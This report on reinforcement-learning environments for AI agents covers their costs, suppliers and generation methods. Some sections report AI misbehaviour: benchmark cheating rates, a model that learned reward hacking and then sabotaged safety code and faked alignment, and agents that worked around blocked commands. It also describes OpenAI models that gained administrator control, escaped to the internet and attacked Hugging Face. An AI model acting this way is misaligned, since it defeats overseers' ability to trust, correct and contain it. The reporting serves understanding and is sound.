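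Cheating rates in 2026 varied widely between models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how five models behaved on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give the newest figures, which come from the security company Gray Swan.

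| Test | Lowest reported rate | Highest reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
| CheatBench, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Grok, 78% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

These tests use different tasks and definitions, so the table doesn't show a trend. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. But within a single test, models of similar age differ so much that cheating can't be an unavoidable result of capability. The UK institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that how a company trains a model matters a great deal.

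The low rates are encouraging, and Barber and Denain also write that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. Still, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of tempting situations would cheat about once in every 125, and a long task may contain several. The rates also include only the cheating that the tests detect.

### When learning to cheat spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025), the researchers gave a pre-trained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from earlier Claude training, chosen because they were vulnerable to cheating.

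The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at the same point in training it started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials where it was asked to work on code for AI safety research, it deliberately weakened the code in ways that could make cheating harder to detect. In half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, its reasoning suggested that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

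The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that after further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. These greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage.

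The study shows that a faulty coding grader can affect behaviour far from the task it was meant to grade. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers made cheating easy to discover. Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating, so a company would still have to repair the grader to teach the intended skill. Rogero notes that later research has found gaps in the method.

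### How well countermeasures work

The first step is to close known loopholes, such as access to later versions of the code or unneeded access to the internet. In environments where Qwen's researchers had done this, attempts that tampered with the tests or scoring program passed less often than average. But 4% of attempts still found an existing copy of the solution, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall.

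The researchers then added a monitor that reads the agent's commands, file changes and network use, and lowers the reward for suspicious shortcuts. At intervals, another agent looked through recent attempts for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three benchmarks:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed using a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
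| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The second row suggests that the model learned to solve more tasks properly. But the same monitor was used both in training and to count the shortcuts, so any shortcut it couldn't detect would count as a proper solution. METR warns that punishing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. It suggests using a monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring code, which removes the reward for cheating without rewarding concealment.

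For tasks that are too open-ended for fixed tests, Qwen's researchers used an agent as the grader. The agent read the specification for a whole program, wrote its own tests and scored the result. At first, it sometimes fixed the program's bugs before grading it, or excused failed tests. Better instructions helped, but adding more rules after that made its grading worse. In a later comparison of models, the best grader, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the strongest of up to four programs 70% of the time, as measured by the original test suites.

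Training on programs that an agent grader had scored highly gave a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size and 24.8 for the full set, which was about twice as large. Such a grader can pick out useful examples, but it isn't yet accurate enough to replace good tests.

### More persistent in the wrong direction

A faulty reward can train an agent to pursue the wrong aim more coherently. If getting hold of the answers earns the same reward as doing the work, training reinforces every step that helped the agent get them, including working around obstacles.

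Rogero describes several cases where agents looked for another method after developers blocked the first. When Qwen's researchers blocked certain GitHub commands, agents tried to get the same information with other commands. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in early July 2026, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to their tests. Doing this takes the same persistence and coordination that companies want agents to use on long projects.

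A faulty reward can also make an agent less coherent. In SpecBench, agents could pass the visible tests with features that each worked alone but didn't share data, so training on those tests would reward a collection of parts over a working program. If a test is too strict, an agent that follows a sound plan to the end gets the same 0 as one that drifts, so the reward doesn't favour following the plan.

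Reward hacking also makes coherence harder to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The Decoder reports that the model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered neither figure reliable. An apparent jump in the length of tasks a model can complete could therefore come partly from counting attempts in which it cheated.

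## What do environments and attempts cost, and who supplies them?

An AI company pays about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website, according to Kourabi and Patel. A faithful copy of a complex product costs far more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging app Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, but in rare cases an especially complex software task can cost $20,000.

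Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals, in which the seller promises not to supply anyone else, cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That premium makes sense if the seller would otherwise expect to sell the same product to four or five buyers.

An environment's cost per task depends on how many tasks share it. A $20,000 website copy with 200 tasks adds $100 to each task. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000, which may be as much as the task itself costs. An expensive copy is hard to justify unless the buyer will use it for many tasks.

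Contracts often cost six or seven figures per quarter. One researcher has seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At the usual task prices, $400,000 buys between 200 and 2,000 tasks.

Chinese prices look broadly similar. Huxiu reports that AI companies pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of what a user did in an application. A complete record of a piece of office work can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). The comparison is loose because a recording doesn't include a grader or an environment to act in.

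### What the attempts cost

Training runs each task many times, so the computing can cost more than the task itself. In August 2025, Mechanize, a start-up that builds software engineering environments, estimated this computing cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). The estimate uses the public price of xAI's model Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens. Mechanize was seeing attempts of around 100,000 tokens and expected them to reach 500,000 within a year. At 500,000 tokens, an attempt would cost $7.50, and the 64 attempts at a task in one training run would cost $480. Using the task five times, in research runs and in final training, would bring the total to $2,400.

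Erdil and colleagues say they took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports sampling 16 answers per question in that training. With 16 attempts, the total would be $600.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a much lower range for a hard software task:

| | Mechanize | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $7.50 | $0.10–$1 |
| Attempts over the task's whole life | 320 | 100–1,000 |
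| Computing cost per task | $2,400 | $10–$1,000 |

Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within Greenblatt's range, so the two disagree about the cost of a single attempt. Greenblatt expected AI companies to train on many smaller tasks and to use little reasoning on most of them. Greenblatt also thought public token prices could easily be three times what a company pays for its own computing.

Removing a threefold markup would reduce Mechanize's $7.50 to $2.50. The rest of the gap must then come from the length of attempts. At $5 per million tokens, $1 buys 200,000 tokens and 10 cents buys 20,000, so Greenblatt's figures fit an average over many tasks better than they fit the longest tasks. Greenblatt agreed that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks.

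The markup has changed a lot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion serving customers in the first half of 2025, just before Mechanize published its estimate, and earned $1.16 billion in revenue, so there was hardly any markup. A year later, it spent $2.38 billion and earned $16.29 billion, almost seven times as much. At that ratio, what Mechanize estimated at $2,400 would cost the company itself about $350. This is only a rough guide, because it applies one company's average markup to another company's price.

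Erdil and colleagues justify using the public price by arguing that a company could sell the computing to customers instead of training with it. The argument is good when chips are scarce, and Anthropic's filing describes more demand than the company can serve. The public price is then a reasonable guide to whether one more attempt is worth running, but a poor measure of what a company actually spends. A company that moved all its training chips to serving customers would also probably have to cut its prices.

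### Attempts ten times longer

A more general formula includes the cost of the task, the environment and the machines that run it:

cost per task = P + E/n + U × G × (L × c + H × m)

P is the price of the task. E is the price of the environment, which n tasks share. Training uses the task U times, with G attempts each time. Each attempt takes L tokens at c per token and H hours of machine time at m per hour.

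Mechanize's estimate covers only U × G × L × c. Here is that part for attempts of different lengths:

| | Tokens per attempt | Cost of one attempt | Attempts per use × uses | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks in mid-2025 | 100,000 | $1.50 | 64 × 5 | $480 |
| Mechanize's forecast | 500,000 | $7.50 | 64 × 5 | $2,400 |
| Ten times longer | 5 million | $75 | 64 × 5 | $24,000 |
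| Ten times longer, and the pass rate falls from 3% to 0.3% | 5 million | $75 | 640 × 5 | $240,000 |

Cost rises in proportion to task length if nothing else changes, but longer tasks also tend to have lower pass rates. If a task is ten times as long and its pass rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, it needs about 640 attempts instead of 64 for the same chance of a mixed group (one with both passes and failures), so it costs a hundred times as much. A company can avoid most of this increase by choosing long tasks that the model already passes a few percent of the time, or by starting some attempts from a saved point near the end.

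The formula leaves out the cost of rereading the whole history, which the model has to do on every turn. An attempt with 100 turns of 5,000 tokens each involves rereading about 25 million tokens, and one with 1,000 such turns would involve about 2.5 billion. Storing earlier calculations makes rereading a token much cheaper than writing one, and summaries shorten the history, but the amount of rereading still grows faster than the length of the attempt.

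The cost of machine time is often negligible. Even if each machine in DeepSeek's cluster cost $10 an hour, a sandbox would cost little more than one cent. Machine time matters more for tasks that involve heavy processing, such as the month-long billing project described earlier, where each attempt took 60 hours of machine time and 3 million tokens. At an assumed 50 cents an hour, 320 attempts would use $9,600 of machine time, compared with $14,400 for tokens at Mechanize's price.

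### Why expensive attempts justify expensive tasks

A bad task wastes all the computing that goes into it. Suppose a company can buy tasks for $100, of which 40% are good enough to teach the model something, or for $1,000, of which 90% are. These shares are invented. The cost of each useful task, including the computing wasted on bad ones, is:

| Computing cost per task | $100 tasks, 40% useful | $1,000 tasks, 90% useful |
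|---|---|---|
| $10 | $275 | $1,122 |
| $2,400 | $6,250 | $3,778 |

The cheap tasks are the better buy until the computing for attempts costs more than $620 per task, after which the expensive ones are better. Erdil and colleagues argue more generally that tasks and computing are complements, so spending too little on one wastes much of the money spent on the other.

A company can weaken this argument by testing each task with a few attempts before using it in full. That would catch tasks that never run but miss many subtler faults, such as a grader that occasionally accepts bad work.

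The argument also doesn't show how expensive tasks should be. Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI companies would spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and that spending on tasks and computing would rise in proportion. Greenblatt agreed with the direction but thought the prediction for the average environment was at least ten times too high. In Greenblatt's view, a company can quickly buy more chips from an industry that already produces them in bulk, but can't increase its spending on good environments nearly as fast.

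The $200 to $2,000 range that Barber and Denain heard about a few months later overlaps with both views. The top is close to what Mechanize predicted, and the bottom is about a tenth of that prediction. Mechanize has a financial interest in the answer, since it sells the kind of carefully built task it recommends.

### An industry of start-ups and staffing companies

The market became widely visible in 2025. In September, *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) described investment by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Barber and Denain cite a news report from the same month that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is the most useful public figure for environments alone, though it reflects planned rather than actual spending.

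By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 new companies selling environments. Almost all were early-stage, with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Most kept their environments secret and sold them under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect instead runs a public hub where anyone can share environments, and pays bounties for new ones. It also sells computing and training software to businesses. The venture capital firm Mayfield reports that Prime Intellect raised $130 million in 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion.

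Older data companies have an advantage in labour. Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing supplied people to write, label or compare data for AI companies before they sold environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main selling point is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than an AI company could hire for it.

Scale AI used to be one of the largest of these companies, with revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta invested in it and hired some of its leaders, several AI companies mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they needed. In February 2026, one of Scale's product heads said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI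 Says*).

Environment builders also need code and records from real companies. Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying failed start-ups just to get another private code repository. According to Huxiu, Humanlaya, a Chinese data company, looks for bankrupt businesses that had about 100 employees at their peak. These businesses' emails, chats and records can show how a real company worked, but the builder still has to recreate the software and connect the records to one another.

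The large buyers follow different strategies. Anthropic is often the first customer of a new environment company, and Kourabi and Patel think it works with more than a dozen. Having many suppliers should drive prices down but makes the suppliers harder to manage, so Anthropic apparently requires most of them to use particular sandbox software. OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams choose what to buy. Google also owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to pay anyone for copies.

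### Mercor's growth in 2026

Mercor started as a recruitment business in 2023 and now supplies experts to most of the leading AI companies. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build general-purpose AI models.

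The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October. That figure projects the pace at that time over a full year, so it isn't directly comparable with the $614 million that Mercor had billed in six months.

These figures cover all of Mercor's work, including experts who grade chatbot answers, so none of them is revenue from environments alone. They also include the money Mercor goes on to pay its experts. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That share would be roughly $410 million of the $614 million.

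The same caution applies to other large figures. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) quotes an analyst's estimate that the business of having experts train AI is worth at least $17 billion, but this covers far more than environments. Huxiu, citing an interview in Forbes, puts Surge's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion, which also includes income from writing questions and rating answers.

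Mercor moved further into environments in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, a New York start-up. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Deeptune had copied hundreds of business applications over two years and that Mercor was already a customer. Deeptune had raised $43 million in March. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had invested personally in that round, mainly with a purchase in mind. The companies didn't disclose the price.

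The two businesses complement each other because Mercor's experts can write tasks and graders, and Deeptune supplies the software in which agents attempt the tasks. Foody argued that environments are the new constraint because models can now learn almost any task that someone can clearly define and score. Mercor has a commercial interest in this argument, since it has just bought Deeptune, which builds environments.

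*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of a year earlier. Mercor plans to sell more to ordinary businesses that want to train and test their own agents. According to 茄子, it has told investors that AI model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Until then, Mercor depends on a few customers that could buy less or do the work themselves.

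### Building in-house and checking the returns

One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies were doing "substantially more" of this work in-house. Doing so saves the companies the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. In some areas, such as AI research, their own staff are also the best experts available.

Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that a company hiring the same people directly at the same pay could save at most about a third of what it pays Mercor. It would then have to recruit and manage them itself. Hiring directly may still be worthwhile for a large buyer. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own data team, and it already has an internal platform for contractors called Feather. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since its launch.

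Meta also collects data from its own employees. AI Central's *Altering the Deal* describes a programme that records keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and occasional screenshots on staff computers, across hundreds of websites and applications. Employees in the United States can't opt out, while those in Europe are exempt under European privacy law. The recordings show how skilled people use complicated software, but Meta would still have to build environments and graders before agents could practise the same work by trial and error.

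Buyers have also become more careful about what they pay for. Huxiu reports that AI companies in China have started calculating the return on each purchase and running ablations, where they train a model with and without a supplier's data and compare the results. Some found the data was a mess and blacklisted the supplier. There are also rumours that suppliers put experts' names on AI-generated data.

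Mercor trained an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists, according to a guide described in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model passed on the first attempt rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, or roughly $35,000 to $345,000 for each percentage point gained. At Mechanize's figure of $480 per task, one training run would add about $925,000.

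Whether that is a good return depends on how much of the gain carries over to other work and how long the tasks remain useful. A supplier's best customers also keep needing new material. According to Huxiu, an AI company that buys 100,000 pieces of data may rework them into 300,000, so a supplier that has covered one branch of law has to move on to another.

### Sales to Chinese companies

American data companies also sell to the Chinese rivals of their American customers. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts these sales at roughly $500 million. That figure covers what the six largest Chinese AI companies spend each year on American data-labelling services of all kinds, and there is no separate estimate for environments. EconoTimes traces the figure to a Forbes investigation, which got it from two entrepreneurs who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

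ChinaTalk connected nine companies with such work: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence doesn't show that all nine sold environments. It is most specific for Mercor, since data that ChinaTalk examined showed sales of software engineering environments to Alibaba.

Some sellers depend on sales to China much more than others. ChinaTalk cites reports that China provided 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but half of AfterQuery's roughly $100 million in annualised revenue.

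Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these purchases contributed greatly to the abilities of the companies' models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They don't give direct evidence. Huxiu's report that Moonshot's Kimi team rarely buys outside data also casts some doubt on the claim, though the team could have bought environments earlier or counted them separately from data.

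A second sale is almost pure profit for the seller because the environment already exists. The seller also has reason to resell it soon, since an environment loses value once models can do its tasks easily. This is why an exclusive deal has to cost so much more. Even exclusivity protects the first buyer only partly, because a supplier that has built a reliable copy of PowerPoint for one customer can build a similar one for the next with fewer mistakes.

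An environment that a leading American company has already used is less likely to be broken, which saves a Chinese buyer some of the computing it would otherwise spend on testing. The United States strictly limits exports of advanced chips to China, but sales of training data have so far met no serious legal obstacles, according to *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, the Bosnian edition's account of the Forbes investigation. ChinaTalk warns that environments for cybersecurity or biology could teach dangerous skills, but its investigation didn't establish that any of the reported sales were in those areas.

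China is also developing its own suppliers. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was in talks in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the reported investors. Huxiu estimates that the Chinese market is six months to a year behind the American one.

### Why checking experts' work is harder than finding them

Riley reports that Mercor says its network includes more than 5 million experts. Pay can reach hundreds of dollars an hour, which attracts people such as Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. According to Gold, Chiao asks a model questions based on real cases and steps in when an answer could mislead or alarm a patient. Experts in the same field agree on a rubric before they grade the answers.

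Founders told Barber and Denain that finding such people isn't the main problem. One called maintaining quality while scaling up the "number one bottleneck", and another said their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality. A researcher said it is hard to motivate contractors and to make sure they don't just have a language model do the work.

Being a good doctor or accountant isn't enough to write good tasks. The writer also has to know what is difficult for current models, describe the goal without giving away the answer, and anticipate how an agent might cheat. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, subject knowledge and long experience with AI models matter more for this work than training in machine learning. Few people have both, and companies also need those people as reviewers.

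Checking is also hard to speed up. If experts cost $100 an hour, having a second expert solve a task blind adds $800 for a one-day task and $16,000 for a 160-hour, month-long one. A long task also delays feedback to its author. Someone who writes a flawed one-hour task can learn of the flaw the same afternoon, but with a month-long task they might repeat the mistake in several others before anyone finishes the first.

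The amount of work to supervise is large. If Mercor paid its contractors an average of $100 an hour, its payments in the first half of 2026 would cover about 4 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full time for those six months. A misunderstanding in one set of instructions could affect hundreds of tasks before a reviewer noticed it.

Finding experts may be getting harder, however. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told Huxiu that building an expert network had become very difficult because it was no longer enough to find an engineer who writes good Python. Mercor also needed to see how that engineer connects a customer database with other tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict the founders, since people with the right qualifications may be easy to find. But longer tasks require more people who have done one particular kind of complex work, and they may be harder to find.

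AI companies face the same shortage of skilled supervision when they do the work themselves. According to Huxiu's sources, about 90% of DeepSeek's researchers work on data and few on algorithms. ByteDance has merged several purchasing and quality-control teams into one department.

### Environment spending compared with computing

Anthropic's $1 billion plan is large for such a new market but small compared with what the company spends on computing. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. Combining this with the half-year figures from Tom's Hardware gives about $14 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, which overlap with most of the year the plan covered. At $1 billion, environments would have cost about 7% as much as computing.

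A comparison with training alone would be more useful. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026. Half of $1 billion is about 8% of that. But the $5.93 billion includes pre-training, experiments and employees' everyday use of Claude, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much went to reinforcement learning. If a third did, environments would cost about a quarter as much as the computing that uses them. That ratio is higher than the tenth Greenblatt expected but well below the rough equality Mechanize argued for.

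The estimates also constrain one another. At $200 per task, $1 billion would buy 5 million tasks. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of computing per task, those would need $12 billion of computing, nearly everything Anthropic spent in those twelve months. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, which would need $1.2 billion of computing. So if Anthropic did spend the $1 billion, either its average task was fairly expensive or its computing cost per task was far below $2,400. If the computing cost was lower, the markup on public token prices could explain much of the difference.

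Even less information is available for other companies. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, but there is no matching figure for environments. Epoch AI has published spending breakdowns for Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. These divide spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and "other", so they don't show any spending on environments separately.

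On these figures, Anthropic could double a $1 billion environment budget for less than a tenth of what it spends on computing. The time of people who can build and check environments therefore seems more likely than money to limit the supply of good ones.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to start a data company, predicts that AI companies will have to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Ho would benefit from that spending. Ho also points to an obstacle that a larger budget doesn't remove. Most work depends heavily on its context, and even a recording of an expert doing it well doesn't show whether another approach would have succeeded. A builder needs to know that to make an environment respond correctly when an agent tries something different.

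## Can environments be generated instead of built by hand?

Models can largely generate environments for software tasks. Companies now produce coding tasks by the hundred thousand, and models do most of the installing, writing and testing that people used to do. Models can also write environments for other kinds of work, sometimes for a few dollars each, but many of the resulting tasks are impossible to complete. Checking that a generated task is solvable, worth learning from and fairly graded is harder than generating it.

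### Harvesting fixes from public repositories

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, holds millions of past fixes like the one for the date bug. Getting each old version of the code to run used to be the slow step, but agents now do it. DeepSeek used its own model as the setup agent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes turning millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes into tens of thousands of working environments, in languages including Python, Java and C++. Fewer than about 5% of the pairs became working environments, a share similar to that in the pipeline Kourabi and Patel described.

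The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, reports that better tools for the setup agent raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2% by reducing trial and error in installing packages and running tests. The project produced over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. The report also warns that a build can seem to succeed because the test command finished without an error, even though it never ran the intended tests. A grader that checks only whether the command finished would then reward every attempt.

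*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the largest published collection, with 807,693 environments built from pull requests. The agent that sets up each environment repeatedly checks its own work, and the system monitors it for cheating. For example, an agent told to write a test that separates fixed code from broken code could write one that just searches the file for a line from the known fix. The team then used the method for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but that score reflects all of the model's training and doesn't show how much the environments contributed.

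The variety of environments matters as well as their number. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) introduced Scale-SWE, which draws on 5,200 repositories, compared with 3,500 for SWE-rebench and 11 for SWE-Gym, an earlier training set. But harvesting only yields problems that somebody has already reported, fixed and tested.

### Planting bugs in working code

A builder can get around that limit by breaking code that works. In the date library, a program might delete the line that checks whether a time occurs twice when the clocks go back. If a test that used to pass now fails, repairing the code becomes a task, and restoring the line is a known solution.

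Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method in *SWE-smith*. For each repository, an agent gets up to 100 steps to install the latest version and run its tests. A person spends about seven minutes confirming the installation. The system then creates candidate bugs, runs the tests on each, and keeps those that break at least one test. Finally, a language model writes a bug report in the style of a GitHub user, based on the bug, a failing test and the test's output.

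They created the bugs in several ways. To compare these, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks of each type, then trained a small model on 507 successful attempts from each:

| How the bug is made | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Tasks Claude solved, out of 1,000 | Small model's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a mistake on purpose | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 802 | 5.7% |
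| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 507 | 8.8% |
| A program makes random changes, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | almost nothing | 745 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past pull request | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 557 | 9.2% |

Deliberate bugs were the easiest to fix and seem to have been the least useful for training. The bugs in the second row are mistakes the model made while trying to write correct code. The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the bottom three methods are indistinguishable as sources of training data. The system also combined several bugs into one task, and these combinations broke a test 96.9% of the time.

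The project produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That is less than 3 cents per task, but the $1,360 covers written bug reports for only about 10,000 of them. Writing the rest at the same price would raise the cost to about 5 cents per task. All tasks from one repository share a container, so the environments take up 295 gigabytes instead of the 50 to 150 terabytes needed for the usual one container per task.

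Using the tasks costs far more than making them. Yang and colleagues had Claude make 17,906 attempts with a limit of $2 each, which could have cost up to $36,000. Claude solved the task in 36% of the attempts. Training Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to imitate 5,016 of the successes raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Because Qwen was imitating a stronger model, which scored 58.2%, the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning on the same tasks would achieve. For a fairer test of the tasks themselves, Yang and colleagues trained a model on 500 successful attempts, the same number as earlier work on SWE-Gym's real bugs. It scored 28.2%, about 8 points more than the model trained on SWE-Gym. The planted bugs came from many more repositories, which may explain the difference.

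Planted bugs still differ from natural ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* finds that SWE-smith's bugs are mostly logic errors, with few of the faults that arise when two parts of a large program disagree about how to call each other or about the current state of some data. Later systems try to correct this:

- *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses real fixes, so that each one becomes an example of correct code turning into buggy code, and trains a model on them to plant bugs elsewhere. In comparisons with SWE-smith, judges thought the bugs from its two versions were more likely to occur in real development 55.9% and 61.2% of the time. A coin toss would give 50%, so the improvement is modest.
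- *SWE-TRACE* (2026) first works out which tests exercise which functions, then plants bugs only in functions that a test covers. Its developers screened over 1,000 repositories and kept 77, from which they generated about 140,000 candidate bugs.
- *SWE-Hub* (2026) includes an agent that plants faults affecting a whole repository and describes only the symptoms a user would notice. Another part of the system sets larger tasks, in which an agent builds several files from a specification.

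Planting and harvesting work well together, because one harvested environment can hold many planted bugs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using both. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes repeatedly modifying environments that have already passed their checks by inserting faults, rewriting the request or making the task harder.

### Having a model write the whole environment

A repository already provides an environment, including code, tests and a history of real use. For most other work, the generator has to create the database and its contents, the tools that act on it, a request and a grader from scratch.

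*AutoEnv* (2025) reports generating environments for an average of $4.12 each. Its generator splits a world into rules for what each action changes, what the agent can see and what earns a reward, so it can vary each separately. The developers produced 36 environments with 358 validated levels, on which seven language models earned between 12% and 49% of the available reward. They built the collection to study how agents learn across different worlds, and found that the benefit of any single learning method shrank quickly as they added environments. Each environment costs far less than the $20,000 that companies pay for a copy of a simple website, but a world with about ten levels is also a much smaller product.

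*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes using the approach in a large training run. An agent built 1,827 environments for general office-style and planning work, creating the environments and their tools, then writing tasks and solutions. Specialised versions start with real material. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes turning expert-reviewed work scenarios from the semiconductor industry into databases, tools and multi-step tasks, then trying the same process on game development to see whether it worked in another field.

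A generator produces many unusable tasks if its output isn't checked. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) studied generated websites and found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the unchecked tasks within a set number of steps. Fixed rules caught simple structural faults but missed broken workflows, such as a form whose result never reaches the next page. A single review of each site by a language model still left many faults that made tasks impossible.

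The researchers then used PPO to train small models on checked and unchecked sites. Those trained on unchecked sites learned little, because the sites caused many of their failures. Models trained on checked sites did better even when rewarded only at the end, and adding rewards for verified progress helped further. The models were tested on other generated sites, so the experiment doesn't show how much they improved on the real web.

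### Having a model play the environment

An environment can be generated without building any software. One language model acts as the agent, and another predicts what a real application would return. If the agent clicks "reserve" for a hotel room, the second model writes the confirmation page, and its responses on later turns must treat the room as taken.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, in which a model simulates the environment. The model reasons step by step about what should change before it responds to the agent. It can draw on a store of past interactions, which starts with records from real environments and grows during training. The system also generates new tasks to suit the agent's current ability. On WebArena, where ordinary reinforcement learning is impractical, DreamGym beat every baseline by over 30%. In settings where ordinary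 training is possible but expensive, it matched GRPO and PPO without using the real environment.

*SynthTools* (2025) applied the idea to tools such as booking or payment services, with models simulating each tool's replies. Its developers removed tools that the models couldn't imitate reliably, which left 73,883 tools across 6,800 environments and 79,925 tasks.

The Qwen team trained a model specifically to simulate environments, using more than 10 million recorded interactions from real environments in seven domains (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026). Agents improved more from reinforcement learning with this simulator than from training in real environments alone. Learning to predict environments also prepared models to act in them, improving results on seven agent benchmarks. But the method first needs real environments to supply the recordings.

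A simulated environment is cheap to run and easy to restore partway through a task, because its whole state is text.

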